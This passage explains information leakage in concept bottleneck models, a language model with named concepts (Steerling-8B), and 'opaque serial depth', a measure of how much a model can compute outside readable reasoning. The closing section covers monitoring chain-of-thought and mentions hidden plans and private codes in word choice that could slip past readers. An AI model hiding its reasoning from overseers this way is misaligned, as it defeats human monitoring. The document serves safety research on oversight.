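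The encoder finished training before the label predictor existed, so it was never trained to help tell odd digits from even ones. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary the encoder has learned between "yes" and "no". Different digits lie at different distances, and the label predictor learned to use these differences. A receiver can therefore find an unintended signal in the output of an encoder it has never influenced. The 2019 speech experiments had not settled whether this could happen.

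Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unnamed unit to hold the extra information. They created synthetic data with three independent yes-or-no properties, where the task was to say whether at least two were present. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A model that knows only two of the properties can reach at most 0.875. A jointly trained model with two named units reached 0.999, so its units must have carried information about the third property as well. Adding an unnamed unit for the third property didn't remove the extra information from the named units. The new unit didn't reliably learn that property, and it sometimes contained information about the others.

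### What yes-or-no concepts cost

The obvious remedy is to round the scores. In a hard concept model, the label predictor receives only "yes" or "no", so scores of 0.6 and 0.9 become the same input. Havasi and colleagues trained the encoder and the label predictor independently on true labels, then averaged the label predictor's answers over the combinations of concepts that were possible according to the encoder.

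They give two reasons why such models are less accurate. The list of concepts may leave out something the task needs. They measure this with a completeness score, where c stands for the concepts, x for the image and y for the answer:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

If the image and the concepts together provide 2 bits of information about the answer, and the concepts alone provide 1.5, the score is 0.75.

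The other reason is that the encoder predicts each concept separately. If an animal has either fur or scales and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the combinations will have both and another quarter neither. CTC had the same problem in translation because it made its choices separately. Havasi and colleagues made the encoder predict the concepts one after another, so that choosing "fur" can rule out "scales". To cover missing concepts, they added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, which the user can leave out when an answer must depend only on the named concepts.

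Havasi and colleagues report that the side channel improved accuracy without harming corrections. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), however, cites them for the claim that side channels sacrifice both readability and correction. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a direct connection from the image may duplicate a named concept, so that changing the concept alone no longer has a clean effect.

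In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) compared graded scores with two kinds of hard model that allow for dependencies between concepts. They deliberately left some relevant attributes off the concept lists. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Graded scores | Hard concepts, predicted in order | Hard concepts, predicted together |
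|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (shape of an object) | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Shapes3D (shape of an object) | 100.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of picture) | 73.8 | 68.9 | 62.3 |
| CUB (bird species) | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1 | 89.9 | 91.8 |

In the first two tasks, the concepts contain very little information about the shape, so the graded model's near-perfect scores must come almost entirely from leakage. For the birds and animals, the concepts are nearly enough on their own, and rounding lowers the score by about four points at most.

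Hard concepts can still leak information in principle. Ten yes-or-no values have 1,024 combinations, enough to give each bird species in the dataset its own. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Independent training limits this leakage, because a label predictor trained only on true concept labels cannot learn which mistakes an encoder makes.

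### A penalty on extra information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual concept loss does not create a bottleneck. It requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent the unit from containing other information. A unit could even encode the entire input image and still satisfy the loss.

They add a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that unit $Z_j$ has about the image X beyond the concept $C_j$. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty for each unit comes down to

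$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the encoder's output, and the target $g(c_j)$ is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The model then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 before the label predictor receives the value.

In the example with the sparrows and bats, the penalty pulls both animals towards 3. If the encoder puts sparrows at 4 and bats at 2, the penalty is 0.5 for each, and a line at 3 separates them correctly 84% of the time despite the noise. If it puts them at 3.5 and 2.5, the penalty is only 0.125 for each, but the line separates them correctly just 69% of the time. Increasing the penalty's weight makes the code less worthwhile.

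To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the attributes they had left off the lists, with and without access to the units. The first number in each cell is the percentage by which the units reduced uncertainty about these attributes, and the second is task accuracy.

| Task | No penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
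| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

The strong penalty removed the leak completely in the two artificial tasks, and accuracy fell to the level reached with hard concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed almost none of the leak. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied pictures.

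The Shapes3D row also shows a weakness in the leakage measure. With a weak penalty, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model named every shape correctly. Hard concepts allow only about 30% accuracy, so information about the shape must still have been leaking. The measure missed this because it covers only the omitted attributes, here the colours of the floor and walls, and not the shape.

The penalty made corrections more reliable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error in ordinary concept models, while models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most.

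### Later measures, and a defence of leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures leakage by shuffling the concept labels so that they no longer relate to the images. A model whose answers depend on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. A hard model stayed at or near chance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but LF-CBM, a design that can work without human concept labels, was almost as accurate as it was before shuffling. Giving LF-CBM the true values of all concepts sharply lowered its accuracy, although it helped the other models. The shuffling test detects any leak that improves the answers, unlike a search for particular omitted attributes.

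*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage directly in terms of mutual information. A unit leaks about the task if it has more information about the answer than the true concept does, $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. For graded scores, these quantities can only be estimated. The paper also states that independent training with hard concepts lowers performance because the two modules can't adapt to each other.

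*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independent model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%.

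Leakage is benign, on this view, if the extra information sits apart from the part of the representation that a person changes. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this with another loss term. During training, the system replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones and measures the error of the resulting answer:

$$L_{\text{int}} = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)$$

Here g is the encoder, f is the label predictor, and $C := c$ means that the concepts have their true values. The unnamed units keep their values, so the label predictor learns to combine these values with correct concepts. With a large weight on this term, several leaky models that had not benefited from corrections began to benefit.

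Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the label predictors' weights. For each species, the hybrid and independent models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs, compared with 4.5 for two independent models with different seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid model uses concepts in much the same way as the independent model, and that the case against leakage often relies on an undefined idea of interpretability.

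That is a good answer to the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but a weaker one on readability. Five large weights on named concepts don't show how much the 500 other inputs contribute together, and the gain of 26 points suggests that those inputs contribute a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model limited to an incomplete list of concepts can't explain more than the hybrid and is also less accurate. But with an independent hard model, a person can at least list everything the label predictor received. The unnamed units also bring back the problem of reuse, because they have no definition that another encoder could follow.

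### A language model with named concepts

A language model has to cover far more subjects than a bird classifier, for which 112 attributes may be enough. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into the library, and trained an annotator that used these concepts to label over a trillion tokens of text.

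The concept module sits between the main network and the output layer. It splits the final hidden vector into a part made of known concepts, a part made of unknown concepts that the model learns without labels, and a residual for whatever remains. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of every possible next token is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \ell_y^{\text{known}} + \ell_y^{\text{unknown}} + \ell_y^{\text{residual}}$$

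A person can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests across a thousandfold range of computation, the penalty for adding the concept module stayed roughly constant, and in larger models a greater share of the predictions came through concepts instead of the residual.

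This last trend doesn't settle how much of a prediction a person can read. Unknown concepts are concepts too in this design, but nobody chose their meanings. An exact sum can also give the wrong impression of what decided the outcome. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and the three parts contribute as follows:

| Next word | Known | Unknown | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
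| tea | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| coffee | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

The known concepts supply more than half of both scores and favour "tea", but the unknown concepts give "coffee" the higher total. It would be more informative to measure how often the known part alone gives the same word as the full sum, or how much worse the model predicts text without the other two parts.

The known concepts could also leak information, because they have graded strengths and train together with the rest of the model, as in the joint models of 2020. The shuffling test would be a useful check for this. Even a concept layer without leakage would describe only the last step before each output, because the many layers below it still pass hidden vectors to each other.

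### Opaque serial depth

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines how much a model can compute between two points that people can read. It focuses on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a harmful plan takes many steps and the model can do only a few of them without writing, part of the plan should appear in the text.

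Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable bottleneck. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the idea earlier in 2026. To measure length, Sheffield and colleagues describe the network as a circuit of small operations, each of which turns two 32-bit values into one. For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they get approximately

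$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and a million tokens of text has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Writing thousands of words of reasoning does not increase this depth, because every path from one step to the next goes through a written token. If the model instead fed its hidden vector back in for 1,000 steps, the depth would be over five million.

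The result depends on what counts as a bottleneck. Sheffield and colleagues set these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce the output by imitating material that people understand. This can be text, code, images or sound.
- The output contains only tokens whose meaning comes from that training, apart from a few markers with a defined purpose.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.
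- No training gradients pass back through the output from later steps.

The interface is required to have roots in natural language because a model trained to predict human writing has to use words roughly as people do. A small vocabulary alone would not ensure this, since a model can learn to use a few hundred new tokens in its own way.

The ban on gradients has a similar purpose. Gradients can push an output in any numerical direction that helps the next module, whether or not the change means anything to a person, as in the simple case of the 0.9 and 0.6 scores for sparrows and bats. Reinforcement learning also changes what a model writes, but Sheffield and colleagues allow it because it mostly searches among outputs that come from the original training. They don't think banning gradients is enough. The experiment with odd and even digits supports them, because the leak appeared without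 any gradients from the label predictor.

The next table applies these conditions to several kinds of interface. Sheffield and colleagues discuss averaged embeddings, added embeddings, invented tokens and hidden vectors. The verdicts on the other interfaces follow from their criteria.

| What passes between the modules | Interpretable bottleneck? |
|---|---|
| A transcript that the receiver treats as ordinary text | Yes |
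| Embeddings averaged by probability, as in LegoSLM | No, because ordinary text never produces such averages |
| Embeddings of several units added together, as in the ranked-list input | No, for the same reason |
| Invented tokens without a human meaning | No |
| Hidden vectors and caches | No |
| Word pieces trained to let a decoder redraw a picture | Probably not, because they serve as a code for other data |
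| Concept scores from joint training | No, because gradients pass through them |

Independently trained hard concepts meet the definition's conditions on gradients and fixed meanings, but they don't come from a model that learned to imitate human material. The definition also fits them poorly because Sheffield and colleagues wrote it for general-purpose models and recommend excluding specialised ones. Steerling-8B's written tokens would probably meet the definition, but its concept layer would not.

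Some of these verdicts are stricter than the evidence on readability requires. A person can inspect ten named word pieces with their probabilities, and in LegoSLM using only those ten gave nearly the full accuracy. The definition excludes such mixtures because a model that can pass them from step to step may learn to reason in them. That risk is greater in a long chain of reasoning than in a single handover from a speech encoder.

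In another respect the definition is lenient, because reasoning that has become garbled still counts as a bottleneck. The definition lets a company work out a model's depth from the design alone, before training, so it can't depend on how the text turns out. Sheffield and colleagues considered also requiring that a model perform equally well when another system paraphrases its reasoning after every few steps. Paraphrasing would probably destroy a private code in the choice of words. They left this condition out because nobody can check it before training, but they recommend that companies measure it.
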